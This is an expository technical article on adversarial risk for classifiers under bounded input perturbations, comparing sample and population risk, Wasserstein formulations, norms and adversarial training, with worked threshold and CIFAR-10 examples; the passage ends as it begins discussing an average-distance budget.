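# Adversarial risk on a finite sample and on the population under bounded input perturbations

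## Risk on a sample, risk on a distribution and bounded perturbations

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "dog". Many image classifiers that do very well on ordinary photographs fail on adversarial examples, which are copies of those photographs with changes too small for a person to notice. Adversarial risk measures this weakness as the classifier's average loss when an adversary may shift every input by a limited amount. The average can be taken over a finite sample, which is all anyone has for training and testing, or over the distribution the sample came from, which is what matters once the classifier is in use. The two averages have the same form but can differ greatly.

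### Inputs, losses and the ball

An input x is a vector of d numbers, and y is its correct label. A data distribution D assigns probabilities to pairs (x, y), and an iid sample consists of n pairs drawn independently from D. The classifier f maps each x to a prediction, and a loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad that prediction is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. Neural network training mostly uses smoother losses, such as the cross-entropy, which also penalize correct predictions made with low confidence.

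The adversary can replace x with any input x′ in the ε-ball around x, which is the set of inputs at distance at most ε from x in a chosen norm. For images, the most common choice is the max-norm (written ℓ∞), where the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel value.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. Each value lies between 0 and 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets ε = 8/255 for this collection. Image files usually store 256 brightness levels, so the adversary may raise or lower each value by up to eight levels. A value of 0.50 can end up anywhere between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. This is a small change to one pixel, but the adversary may change all 3,072 values by the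 full amount at once.

The *adversarial loss* of f at (x, y) is the largest loss of f on the ε-ball around x, with the label y held fixed. Under the 0-1 loss, it is 1 if f misclassifies even one point in the ball, and 0 otherwise.

### Four averages

Risk can be defined with or without an adversary, and averaged over a sample or over the distribution, which gives four quantities. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) define all four in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. In the table, each maximum is taken over the ε-ball around the input.

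| | Average over the sample | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|
| Clean risk | (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) | E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] |
| Adversarial risk | (1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(f(xᵢ′), yᵢ) | E[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) ] |

The lower left entry is the *empirical adversarial risk* and the lower right is the *population adversarial risk*. The *robust generalization gap* of a trained classifier is its population adversarial risk minus its empirical adversarial risk on its training sample.

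Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, write the left column as a special case of the right one. A sample defines an empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each of the n examples, and substituting it for D turns the population formula into the empirical one. When ε = 0, the ball contains only x, and the adversarial row becomes the clean row. For any larger ε, the adversarial risk is at least as high as the clean risk, because the adversary can always leave the input unchanged.

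The maximum is inside the average, so the adversary finds the worst point for each input separately before the losses are averaged. An adversary that had to apply the same shift to every input would be weaker, and the maximum would then be outside the average. Each input also has its own perturbation budget, so leaving one input unchanged does not allow a larger change to another.

### Who knows what

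In the game Yin and colleagues describe, the learner receives n unaltered examples and chooses a classifier. The adversary then sees the classifier and, for each fresh pair (x, y) from D, picks the point in the ball around x that maximizes the loss. This is called a *white-box* attack because the adversary knows the classifier, the input and its label. The learner knows nothing about D beyond the sample. The attack happens at test time, so it is also called evasion. Poisoning, in which the adversary tampers with the training data, is a different problem.

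The adversary in these formulas also has unlimited computing power. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that such definitions require only that a bad point exists within the allowed perturbation, and that finding it may be infeasible. A real attack therefore gives a lower bound on the adversarial loss, which equals the true value only if the attack finds a worst point.

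### The label stays fixed

In the adversarial loss, y is the label of the original x, and it stays the same for every input in the ball. This seems harmless for small balls around photographs, since a photograph of a dog still shows a dog when every pixel is a few levels brighter or darker. Croce and colleagues use radii from the earlier literature, which researchers chose so that no allowed change should alter the true label.

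Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the max-norm distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 between training images and 0.220 between test and training images. Two balls of radius 8/255 (about 0.031) meet only if their centres are within about 0.063 of each other, so no ball around a training or test image touches a ball around a training image of another class. Yang and colleagues note that they measured only these images, and that classes could lie closer together in the underlying distribution.

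Disjoint balls are also weaker evidence for a fixed label than they may appear, because the true label could change at a point in a ball where there is no photograph. User studies by Sharif and co-authors suggest that some CIFAR-10 images change their true label under max-norm changes of 0.1, well above the usual allowance. Yet the balls in Yang's training data would still not touch at that radius, because their centres would have to be within 0.2 of each other. The fixed label is therefore a reasonable approximation at 8/255 but a doubtful one at three times that radius.

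In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2019), Suggala, Prasad and colleagues reported those user studies as part of a broader argument that a classifier should not be penalized for changing its prediction when the true label also changes. They therefore compare predictions with a reference classifier, which for photographs would be human vision, and allow the adversary only perturbations that leave the reference label unchanged. They also count only the errors that the adversary adds to those made on clean inputs.

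Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) support this objection in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* with an example in which inputs are strings of bits and the correct label depends on whether a certain group of those bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit in the group flips the correct label. If the label is kept fixed, an adversary who may flip one bit can therefore give even the *true* labelling rule an adversarial risk of 1. Gourdeau and colleagues, like Diochnos and colleagues, prefer to compare the prediction at the perturbed point with the true label there.

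People use the fixed label mostly because they can compute with it. Evaluating the loss at x requires the classifier and the label of x, which the sample supplies. Comparing the classifier's output with the true label at x′ requires someone or something that can label points outside the sample. Most of the literature that *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) reviews uses the fixed label, as do the results in the following sections unless otherwise stated.

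### A threshold on a line

We will use the following one-dimensional example several times. Inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and the correct label is the sign of the input. The classifier predicts +1 for inputs at or above a threshold t and −1 for inputs below it. The loss is the 0-1 loss, and the adversary may move each input by at most ε = 0.1.

The classifier errs exactly on the inputs between 0 and t. Since the density is 1/2, the clean risk is |t|/2, which is zero at t = 0.

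For the adversarial risk it helps to use a formula from *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020). For each class, take the set of points where the classifier gives the wrong answer for that class, widen this set by ε in every direction, and ask how likely an input of the class is to fall in the widened set. Now go through the two classes, with t between −0.1 and 0.1:

- For label +1, the wrong answers lie below t. Widening moves the edge up to t + 0.1. The positive inputs below that edge run from 0 to t + 0.1 and have probability (t + 0.1)/2.
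- For label −1, the wrong answers lie at t and above. Widening moves the edge down to t − 0.1. The negative inputs above that edge run from t − 0.1 to 0 and have probability (0.1 − t)/2.

The population adversarial risk is (t + 0.1)/2 + (0.1 − t)/2 = 0.1 for every threshold t between −0.1 and 0.1, because moving the threshold to the right exposes more positive inputs and protects exactly as many negative ones.

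Beyond that range the cancellation stops. Once t exceeds 0.1, the adversary cannot cause an error on any negative input, so raising t further only adds errors on positive inputs, and the risk is (t + 0.1)/2. At t = 0.3 the risk is 0.2. It rises until t = 0.9, where the adversary can cause an error on every positive input, and then stays at 0.5. The risk at −t is the same as at t.

The perfect classifier, t = 0, has an adversarial risk of 0.1. A threshold at t = 0.1 has the same adversarial risk, although it misclassifies 5% of clean inputs. At t = 0, all of the risk comes from inputs within 0.1 of the boundary between the classes, and a sample of ten points may well contain none of them.

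The order of operations also matters in this example, because the error rate is lower if the adversary has to shift all inputs by the same amount. At t = 0, a common shift of +0.1 moves the inputs between −0.1 and 0 over the threshold and leaves the positive ones correctly classified, and a common shift of −0.1 does the reverse. Both give an error rate of 0.05, half of what the adversary achieves by choosing a shift for each input separately.

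The example also shows the effect of the label convention. Under the definition of Suggala and colleagues, with the true sign as the reference, the threshold at 0 has no adversarial risk, since its prediction changes only where the correct label changes. A threshold at 0.05 has some, because inputs between 0.05 and 0.15 can be moved to just above 0, where they are still positive but the classifier calls them negative. This adds errors with probability 0.05. Their definition therefore makes t = 0 the only best threshold, whereas the fixed label leaves an interval of thresholds tied.

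With a larger ball, the fixed-label convention can favor a classifier that ignores its input. The threshold at 0 has adversarial risk ε for ε up to 1, while a classifier that always answers +1 has adversarial risk 0.5 whatever ε is. The constant classifier therefore has the lower risk once ε passes 0.5. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* notes the same effect for strings of bits in the extreme case, where the ball covers the entire space and the classifier with the lowest fixed-label risk is a constant. This problem does not arise when the classes are far apart compared with ε. The threshold example is useful because a tenth of its inputs violate that condition.

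### Where the minimum of a maximum comes from

The now standard way of training against such an adversary goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They proposed choosing the model's parameters θ so as to solve

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ is the perturbation and L is the loss. They did not claim the form as new. Problems of this type, they note, have a long history in robust optimization, the study of decisions that must hold up under the worst case of uncertain data, and go back to the statistician Abraham Wald. What Mądry and colleagues added was the observation that the two halves of the formula cover most earlier work on adversarial examples. The inner maximum is the problem of attacking a given network, and the outer minimum is the problem of training a network that withstands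 the attack.

In practice, they approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent. This method starts from a point in the ball, repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back into the ball whenever it leaves. Training then updates θ on the perturbed inputs instead of the originals, a procedure called *adversarial training*.

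Their formula defines risk as an expectation over D, and their guarantee that a model with nearly vanishing risk is robust to every allowed attack refers to that same expectation. Training has no access to it and instead uses the mean over n examples, as written down by Yin and colleagues. A low mean describes the model's loss only within the perturbation balls around those n examples.

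## The adversary's strategies on a sample and on a distribution

An adversary that knows the classifier can solve its problem the same way on a sample and on a distribution, by choosing where to move each input separately. A sample of n examples requires n such choices, whereas a distribution requires one for every input that could occur. There are usually infinitely many of these, which raises mathematical difficulties that don't arise with a sample.

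### A product of balls

Let the sample be (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). A strategy on this sample is a list of points x₁′, …, xₙ′, where each xᵢ′ lies in the ε-ball around xᵢ. Each point has d coordinates, so the list is a single point in nd-dimensional space. The set of allowed lists is the product of the n balls, so the adversary can choose each point independently of the others. For 50,000 photographs the size of those in CIFAR-10, the space has 50,000 × 3,072 dimensions, or about 154 million.

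In the threshold example from the previous section, with ε = 0.1, suppose the sample consists of the inputs −0.62 and −0.31 with label −1 and the inputs 0.04 and 0.55 with label +1. The ball around each input is an interval of length 0.2, and the adversary's strategies form a four-dimensional box with sides [−0.72, −0.52], [−0.41, −0.21], [−0.06, 0.14] and [0.45, 0.65].

Searching a set with 154 million dimensions sounds hopeless, but the search breaks up into small pieces. The adversary wants to maximize the mean loss (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ′), yᵢ). The point xᵢ′ appears in only one term of this sum, and choosing it does not restrict the choice of any other point. Therefore

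max over all lists of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ′), yᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over xᵢ′ in the ball around xᵢ of ℓ(f(xᵢ′), yᵢ) ].

No list gives a value above the right-hand side, since each of its terms is at most the maximum over the corresponding ball. The list that puts every input at its worst point attains the right-hand side, which is the empirical adversarial risk. In *Adversarial flows*, Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) write the objective of adversarial training in this form, with a separate attack problem for each training example.

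The problem splits only because the strategies form a product, which a shared budget or a common perturbation would rule out.

In the example with the threshold at 0, the adversary solves a small problem for each of the four inputs. It can cause an error on the input 0.04 by pushing it below the threshold, but it cannot cause an error on the other three. The empirical adversarial risk is therefore 1/4, while the population adversarial risk of the same classifier is 0.1.

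Strictly speaking, "maximum" should read "supremum", the smallest number that the loss never exceeds in the ball. The 0-1 loss always reaches its supremum because it has only two possible values, and a continuous loss reaches it because the ball includes its boundary. Other losses may come arbitrarily close to the supremum without reaching it.

### Randomizing and splitting

The adversary could also choose a probability distribution qᵢ on the ball around xᵢ and draw xᵢ′ from it, instead of choosing a single point. The expected loss on example i is then the average of ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ) over qᵢ, which cannot exceed the supremum of that loss over the ball. Putting all the probability on a worst point is therefore at least as good for the adversary as any mixture.

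In the four-point sample, suppose the adversary moves the point at 0.04 to −0.01 with probability 0.7 and leaves it alone otherwise. The expected loss on this point is 0.7, whereas moving it every time gives a loss of 1.

The adversary also gains nothing by splitting an example's mass. The empirical distribution gives each example a mass of 1/n, and the adversary might send 70% of that mass to one point and 30% to another. The example then contributes the same weighted average to the mean loss as in the previous calculation.

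Both conclusions assume that the adversary sees a fixed classifier before it moves. Randomness can be useful if the adversary must instead commit to a strategy before the learner does.

### Maps, kernels and perturbed distributions

When the inputs come from a distribution, the adversary's strategy must cover every possible input, so a list of n points is not enough to describe it. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) compares three ways to describe such a strategy.

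The most direct description uses *maps*. For each label y, the adversary chooses a function m_y that sends every input x to a point m_y(x) at distance at most ε. The same input with the same label always goes to the same place. There is one map per label because the harmful direction depends on the label. Against a threshold classifier, for example, the adversary can move every positive input down by 0.1 and every negative input up by 0.1:

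m₊(x) = x − 0.1 and m₋(x) = x + 0.1.

These two formulas cover the interval from −1 to 1. The map risk is the supremum of E[ ℓ(f(m_y(x)), y) ] over all allowed maps.

A *Markov kernel* is a randomized rule that assigns to each input x and label y a probability distribution over points x′. The adversary draws the new input x′ from this distribution, and x′ must lie within ε of x with probability 1. The kernel risk is the supremum, over all allowed kernels, of the expected loss at x′.

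The third description specifies only the *perturbed distribution* D′ that results from the individual moves. The adversary may choose any D′ whose ∞-Wasserstein distance from D satisfies W∞(D, D′) ≤ ε, provided the labels do not change. The distribution risk is the supremum of the clean risk over all such D′.

A *coupling* of two distributions is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x follows the first and x′ follows the second, so it is a plan for turning the first into the second. W∞ is the smallest r for which some coupling keeps x and x′ within r of each other with probability 1.

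Other Wasserstein distances average over the plan, so they can be small even if a little mass travels far. Suppose the best plan moves 1% of the mass by a distance of 1 and leaves the rest in place. The distance W_p, which is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distance moved, is 0.01 for p = 1, 0.1 for p = 2 and about 0.63 for p = 10. As p grows, W_p approaches W∞, which equals 1 here however small the fraction of mass that moves. W∞ therefore matches an adversary whose perturbation bound applies to each input separately.

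Pydi and Jog keep the labels fixed by perturbing the inputs of each class separately and leaving the class frequencies unchanged. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) does so by setting the distance between two labelled inputs to infinity whenever their labels differ, so moving a labelled input a finite distance cannot change its label.

The three risks come in a fixed order:

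map risk ≤ kernel risk ≤ distribution risk.

Every map is a kernel that gives probability 1 to a single point for each x. Every kernel produces pairs (x, x′) within ε of each other, and their joint distribution is a coupling between D and some allowed D′. The adversary's options therefore grow from maps to kernels to couplings.

A kernel can give the adversary strictly more options than a map. If all the inputs of a class are at 0, a map has to move them together, while a kernel can send half of them to −ε and half to +ε. Whether the extra options ever increase the risk depends on how these three risks relate to the *expected pointwise maximum*, the formula with the maximum inside the average that defines the population adversarial risk.

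### When the average exists

That formula has a technical gap. To average a function over a distribution, we need the probability that the function exceeds c, for every level c. Standard probability theory guarantees that this probability exists if the set of points where the function exceeds c is a *Borel set*, meaning one that can be built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A union is countable if its members can be listed in a sequence.

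The adversarial loss at x exceeds c exactly when the ε-ball around x contains a point a where the ordinary loss exceeds c. So the set of x where the adversarial loss exceeds c is the union of the ε-balls around all such points a. There are usually uncountably many of these balls, and an uncountable union of balls need not be a Borel set.

On a line, expanding a Borel set by ε always gives a Borel set, because the result is a union of intervals of length 2ε, which differs from an open set by at most countably many endpoints. Pydi and Jog construct a counterexample in three dimensions with Euclidean distance. They begin with a Borel set S inside the square [−ε, ε]² whose projection onto the horizontal axis is not Borel. They then bend the square into half of a cylinder with radius ε by sending (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂, √(ε² − x₂²)). The image of S under this map is the set A.

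The distance from a point (a, 0, 0) on the axis of the cylinder to a point of A with first coordinate x₁ is √((x₁ − a)² + ε²), which is at most ε only if x₁ = a. The axis point therefore lies within ε of A exactly when a belongs to the shadow of S. If the set of all points within ε of A were Borel, the part of it on the axis would also be Borel. But that part is the shadow, which is not Borel. A classifier that errs exactly on A therefore has a well-defined clean risk, but its adversarial loss is not a Borel function.

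The usual fix is to work with a larger family of sets, the *universally measurable* sets. A set is universally measurable if, for every distribution, it lies between two Borel sets of equal probability, one inside it and one around it. Its probability is then that common value. Pydi and Jog show that widening a Borel set by ε always gives a universally measurable set, so the expected pointwise maximum exists for every Borel loss. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, prove that the supremum over a ball of a universally measurable function is also universally measurable. This allows a theorem to cover all universally measurable classifiers.

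If the data have a density, a simpler argument shows why the probability exists. The region that the adversary can exploit lies between two Borel sets: the points at distance less than ε from the error region and the points at distance at most ε from it. These sets differ only by a shell of points at distance exactly ε. Pydi and Jog prove that this shell has zero volume, because near each of its points, at every small scale, there is a ball of comparable size that contains no point of the shell. Since the data have a density, the shell also has zero probability.

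One could also replace the exact region with one of these Borel sets from the start, but this would model the adversary slightly incorrectly. With the threshold at 0, a positive input at exactly 0.1 is at distance 0.1 from the error region, so the version with "at most ε" counts it as an error. But the adversary can move it only as far as 0, where the classifier still answers +1. Pydi (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, adds that neither version equals the clean risk when ε = 0. The strict version then reports no errors for any classifier, because no point is at a distance less than zero from the error region. The other version adds the boundary of the error region, which can be very large. If a classifier errs on a class only where all coordinates are rational numbers, every input lies on that boundary.

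Measurability matters for theorems about all classifiers. It does not affect the adversarial risk on a sample, which is an average of n numbers, or a network whose loss varies continuously with the input, since the worst loss in a ball then varies continuously with the ball's centre. Pydi and Jog think that neglecting measurability may be harmless in applied work but report that doing so has led to incorrect proofs in theory. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, correct two errors in their earlier theorem statements, one of which concerned the measurability of widened sets in general metric spaces.

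### Moving inputs and moving the distribution

With the average in place, the central result of this section is an equation between two descriptions of the adversary. For a distribution D, a classifier f and a bounded Borel loss,

E_D[ sup over x′ in the ball around x of ℓ(f(x′), y) ] = sup over D′ of E_D′[ ℓ(f(x), y) ],

where D′ ranges over the distributions with W∞(D, D′) ≤ ε and unchanged labels. The left side is the adversarial risk on D. The right side is the worst clean risk on any distribution near D.

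Frank and Niles-Weed prove the equation for the inputs of a single class in d-dimensional space, and Pydi and Jog prove it in more general spaces. Summing the equation over the classes, weighted by their frequencies, gives the version for labelled data, which Tao and colleagues state directly.

The shorter half of the proof shows that no allowed distribution D′ has a clean risk above the adversarial risk on D. For any allowed D′, some coupling pairs each x from D with an x′ from D′ that has the same label and lies within ε of x. Since x′ is in the ball around x, the loss at x′ is at most the supremum of the loss over that ball. Averaging this inequality over the coupling gives the result, because the left side depends only on x′ and averages to the clean risk on D′, while the right side depends only on x and averages to the adversarial risk on D. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness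 of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) contains the same argument in one line.

To prove the other inequality, we construct an allowed D′ whose clean risk is close to the adversarial risk. Fix a small δ > 0. For each input x and label y, we choose a point m_y(x) in the ball around x where the loss is within δ of its supremum over the ball. Moving every input to its chosen point gives the distribution D′. No input moves farther than ε, so D′ is allowed, and its clean risk is at least the adversarial risk minus δ. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the two sides of the equation are equal.

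Picking the points to which the adversary moves the inputs is straightforward on a sample, since it involves only n choices. On a distribution, there are uncountably many choices, and some sets of choices could produce a map so irregular that the moved inputs would have no well-defined distribution. Pydi and Jog therefore use a *measurable selection theorem*, a result from stochastic control theory which guarantees that some near-worst set of choices forms a universally measurable map.

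We can check this with the threshold at 0. Moving the positive inputs down by 0.1 spreads them uniformly from −0.1 to 0.9, and moving the negative inputs up by 0.1 spreads them uniformly from −0.9 to 0.1. On this new distribution, positive inputs fall below the threshold with probability 0.05, and negative inputs fall above it with probability 0.05. So the clean risk is 0.1, the same as the adversarial risk on the original distribution.

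For the 0-1 loss, the equation means that the greatest probability an adversary can move into a region is the probability that a point starts within ε of it. This justifies the previous section's method of widening the error region by ε and measuring how much of the class falls inside.

### When the risks are equal

The proof also shows that the map, kernel and distribution risks are equal, so the options that maps lack never increase the risk. The near-worst map m brings the map risk to within δ of the expected pointwise maximum, and the coupling argument shows that the distribution risk cannot exceed that maximum. The kernel risk lies between the map risk and the distribution risk. As δ goes to zero, it follows that all three risks equal the expected pointwise maximum.

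Pydi and Jog state their conditions more cautiously. For general losses, they equate the distribution risk with the expected pointwise maximum whenever the loss is Borel (or belongs to a somewhat wider class). They extend this equality to maps and kernels only if the loss is also *upper semi-continuous*, meaning its value at a point is never below the limit of its values nearby. But their construction of near-worst maps does not use this extra condition. The condition ensures that some map reaches the supremum exactly.

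For example, a loss that equals x′ for 0 ≤ x′ < 1 and 0 for x′ ≥ 1 lacks the property. For an input at 1 with ε = 0.1, the adversary can achieve a loss of 0.99 or 0.999 by moving the input slightly below 1, but no point in the ball has a loss of 1. The risk is still the same under every description, but the adversary has no best strategy.

With two classes and the 0-1 loss, Pydi and Jog show that equality holds and a best map exists for every Borel decision region. Semi-continuity is unnecessary because the loss is always 0 or 1, so any point whose loss is within 1/2 of the supremum attains it.

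Frank and Niles-Weed also prove a converse that explains why W∞ is the right distance. If, for every bounded continuous function, the average over D′ is no higher than the average over D of the function's supremum over the ε-ball around each input, then D′ lies within W∞ distance ε of D. The W∞ ball thus contains exactly the distributions that respect the pointwise bound. A ball based on an average distance would let the adversary move some inputs farther than ε in exchange for moving others less.

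Tao and colleagues apply the equation to a different attacker, who shifts the training inputs by at most ε and leaves their labels correct, aiming to reduce the model's accuracy on clean data. W∞ is symmetric, so if the tampered distribution lies within ε of the original, the original also lies within ε of the tampered one. The clean risk on the original data is therefore at most the adversarial risk on the tampered data, and adversarial training on the tampered data lowers an upper bound on the clean risk. This guarantee no longer holds if the defender trains with a smaller radius than the attacker used. When the two distributions are the n training examples before and after tampering, the bound covers only the n original examples, and extending it to new inputs requires a separate argument about sampling.

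### The ball around a sample

The equation holds for any distribution, including the empirical distribution Dₙ of a sample. The distributions within W∞ distance ε of Dₙ are exactly those that spread each example's mass of 1/n within that example's ball. They have the form (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ, where qᵢ is a distribution on the ball around xᵢ with the label fixed at yᵢ.

The lists x₁′, …, xₙ′ from the product of balls correspond to the cases where every qᵢ is a point mass. The W∞ ball is larger because it includes every way of splitting an example's mass, but splitting does not help the adversary, so the worst clean risk over the ball is still the mean of n separate suprema. For a sample, the equation reduces to the identity at the start of this section.

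For the population, the allowed distributions D′ come from moving the whole of D, including inputs that are not in the sample. A classifier with low empirical adversarial risk has low clean risk on *every* distribution near Dₙ. If the true distribution D were one of them, low adversarial risk on the training data would by itself guarantee low clean risk on fresh data.

D is generally not in that ball. It lies outside whenever some region has positive probability under D and contains no point within ε of a training example with the same label. In the four-point sample, the inputs between 0.7 and 1 form such a region. The best plan for turning D into this sample must move some mass from near 0.5 to 0.04, so the W∞ distance is 0.46, far above the radius of 0.1. Adding a fifth example would make the distance infinite, because half of the population has label +1, no sample of five can match that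 fraction, and no plan may change a label.

A radius that limits the adversary therefore does not account for sampling error. The set of all the adversary's strategies on the n training inputs may not even contain the clean distribution of future inputs.

### One rule for the adversary, a sampling problem for the learner

Against a known classifier, the adversary's best strategy is to move each input x, with label y, to a point in the ball of radius ε around x where the loss for y is highest, or nearly so. This pointwise rule depends only on the classifier, x, y and ε, not on n, the sample or the distribution D. The adversary applies the same rule to each of the n inputs in a sample or to each new input drawn from D.

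The adversary therefore has nothing to estimate and needs no training data of its own. It can attack the first fresh input as effectively as the millionth. Finding a worst point may still take a lot of computation, but the adversary searches each ball separately, and the difficulty does not depend on where the input came from. This assumes the white-box setting, since an adversary without access to the classifier would first have to learn something about it.

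The learner, by contrast, has to choose one classifier for all inputs before it encounters most of them. The best classifier depends on how probable each input is, which the learner can estimate only from the sample.

The adversary can choose a perturbation for each input separately, but the learner can't choose its predictions this way, even if it knows the distribution D. Without an adversary and with the 0-1 loss, a learner who knew D could simply predict the more probable label at each x. Awasthi and colleagues point out that this fails for the adversarial loss, which depends on the predictions in the whole ball around x. Changing the prediction at a single point can alter the loss of every input within ε of it.

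On the four-point sample, the threshold t = −0.2 has an empirical adversarial risk of 0. The adversary can raise −0.31 only to −0.21, still below the threshold, and can lower 0.04 only to −0.06, still above it. The threshold t = 0 has an empirical adversarial risk of 0.25, so a learner who compares the two on the sample prefers −0.2. But t = 0 is better on the population, where its adversarial risk is 0.1, compared with 0.15 for t = −0.2. The same adversarial strategy, subtracting 0.1 from positive inputs and adding 0.1 to negative ones, is optimal against both thresholds on both the sample and the population.

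## How the norm and the per-input limit shape the adversary's options

On a line, all the common norms measure distance the same way, so the threshold example could not show the effect of choosing a norm. With many coordinates, the norm determines whether the adversary does best by making many small changes or a few large ones. Instead of a separate limit for each input, we could choose to give the adversary a budget for the average change, or require it to apply one perturbation to every input. In both cases, the adversary's problem on a sample differs from its problem on the population.

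### The dual norm

A linear classifier with weights w and constant b computes the score w·x + b for an input x and predicts the score's sign. The *margin* of an example with label y, which is −1 or +1, is y(w·x + b). The margin is positive when the prediction is correct, and its absolute value is how much the score must change before the prediction flips.

Adding δ to x changes the margin by y w·δ. This change does not depend on x, so the adversary only has to find the δ in the ball that makes it as negative as possible. The answer involves the *dual norm* of w, written ‖w‖\*, which Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, define in the standard way as the largest value of w·u over all vectors u of norm at most 1. Since the ball contains −δ whenever it contains δ, the adversary can lower the margin equally far for both labels, and the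 lowest margin it can reach is

y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖\*.

The dual norm takes a different form for each ball:

- In the max-norm (ℓ∞), every coordinate may change by ε regardless of the others. The adversary moves each one in the harmful direction and gains ε times the size of its weight. The total is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.
- In the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change to ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. The adversary reaches this limit by moving x parallel to w.
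- In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, the adversary puts its whole allowance into the coordinate with the largest weight and gains ε times that weight.

In general, the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

A linear classifier with d = 100 weights, all equal to 0.1, has ‖w‖₁ = 10 and ‖w‖₂ = 1. An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius 0.1 can reduce the margin by 1.0, while an ℓ2 perturbation of the same radius can reduce it by only 0.1. An example with margin 0.5 is therefore safe from the ℓ2 adversary but not from the ℓ∞ one. The ℓ∞ adversary can change all 100 coordinates by 0.1 each, but the ℓ2 adversary can change them by only 0.01 each if it changes them all equally.

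A classifier with one weight of 1 and 99 weights of 0 has ‖w‖₁ = ‖w‖₂ = 1, so the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversaries can each reduce its margin by 0.1. The ℓ2 adversary can do the same to the classifier that spreads its weights, but the ℓ∞ adversary can reduce that classifier's margin by ten times as much. The factor of ten is √d, the largest possible ratio of ‖w‖₁ to ‖w‖₂, and it also makes the generalization bounds for some linear classes depend on the dimension.

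With the formula, evaluating the adversarial risk no longer requires a search over perturbations. If the loss never rises as the margin grows, the adversarial loss is the ordinary loss at the margin reduced by ε‖w‖\*. With the 0-1 loss, the empirical adversarial risk is the share of the n examples with margins below ε‖w‖\*, and the population adversarial risk is the probability of such a margin (apart from ties).

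With more than two classes, the classifier scores each class and predicts the one with the highest score. Yin and colleagues show that an ℓ∞ adversary can narrow the gap between the scores of the true class y and another class k by up to ε‖w_k − w_y‖₁. This amount differs by class, so the best class to target depends on the input.

Close to x, a linear function approximates a neural network's smooth loss, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. Under this approximation, an adversary limited to an ℓ∞ ball gains most by moving each pixel value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. This is the *fast gradient sign method*, an early attack that takes very little compute. The gradient changes as the input moves, so projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead. Bai and colleagues used the linear approximation to estimate a lower bound on the share of a network's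 accuracy that survives an attack. At radius 8/255, the estimate for some networks exceeded the share that survived actual attacks, so it was no longer a lower bound.

### Cubes and spheres in 3,072 dimensions

In d dimensions, an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a cube with sides of length 2ε, and an ℓ2 ball is a solid sphere. At a corner of the cube, every coordinate has changed by ε, so the corner lies ε√d from the centre in Euclidean distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and a radius of 8/255, this distance is 0.0314 × 55.4, or about 1.74. Most other points in the cube are also far from the centre. The distance of a random point from the centre is close to ε√(d/3), which is about 1.00 in this example.

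For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, RobustBench uses a radius of 0.5. This allows the adversary to change

- one value by 0.5, which is sixteen times the ℓ∞ allowance,
- 254 values by 8/255 each, or
- all 3,072 values by about 2.3 brightness levels each.

The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 do not contain each other, and which adversary is stronger depends on the classifier. Against a linear classifier with weights w, the ℓ∞ adversary can reduce the margin by (8/255)‖w‖₁ and the ℓ2 adversary by 0.5‖w‖₂. If all 3,072 weights are equal, the ℓ∞ adversary's reduction is about 3.5 times as large as the ℓ2 adversary's. If only one weight is nonzero, the ℓ2 adversary's reduction is about sixteen times as large as the ℓ∞ adversary's. An adversarial risk is therefore hard to interpret unless both the norm and the radius are given.

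### A budget for the average

A per-input limit leaves some of the adversary's allowance unused. An input more than ε from the decision boundary can't be moved across it, and an input very close to the boundary needs only part of its ε. If only the *average* distance moved had to stay within ε, the adversary could use the unused allowance on other inputs. The distributions it could produce would then form a ball in the 1-Wasserstein distance W₁, whereas the per-input limit corresponds to W∞.

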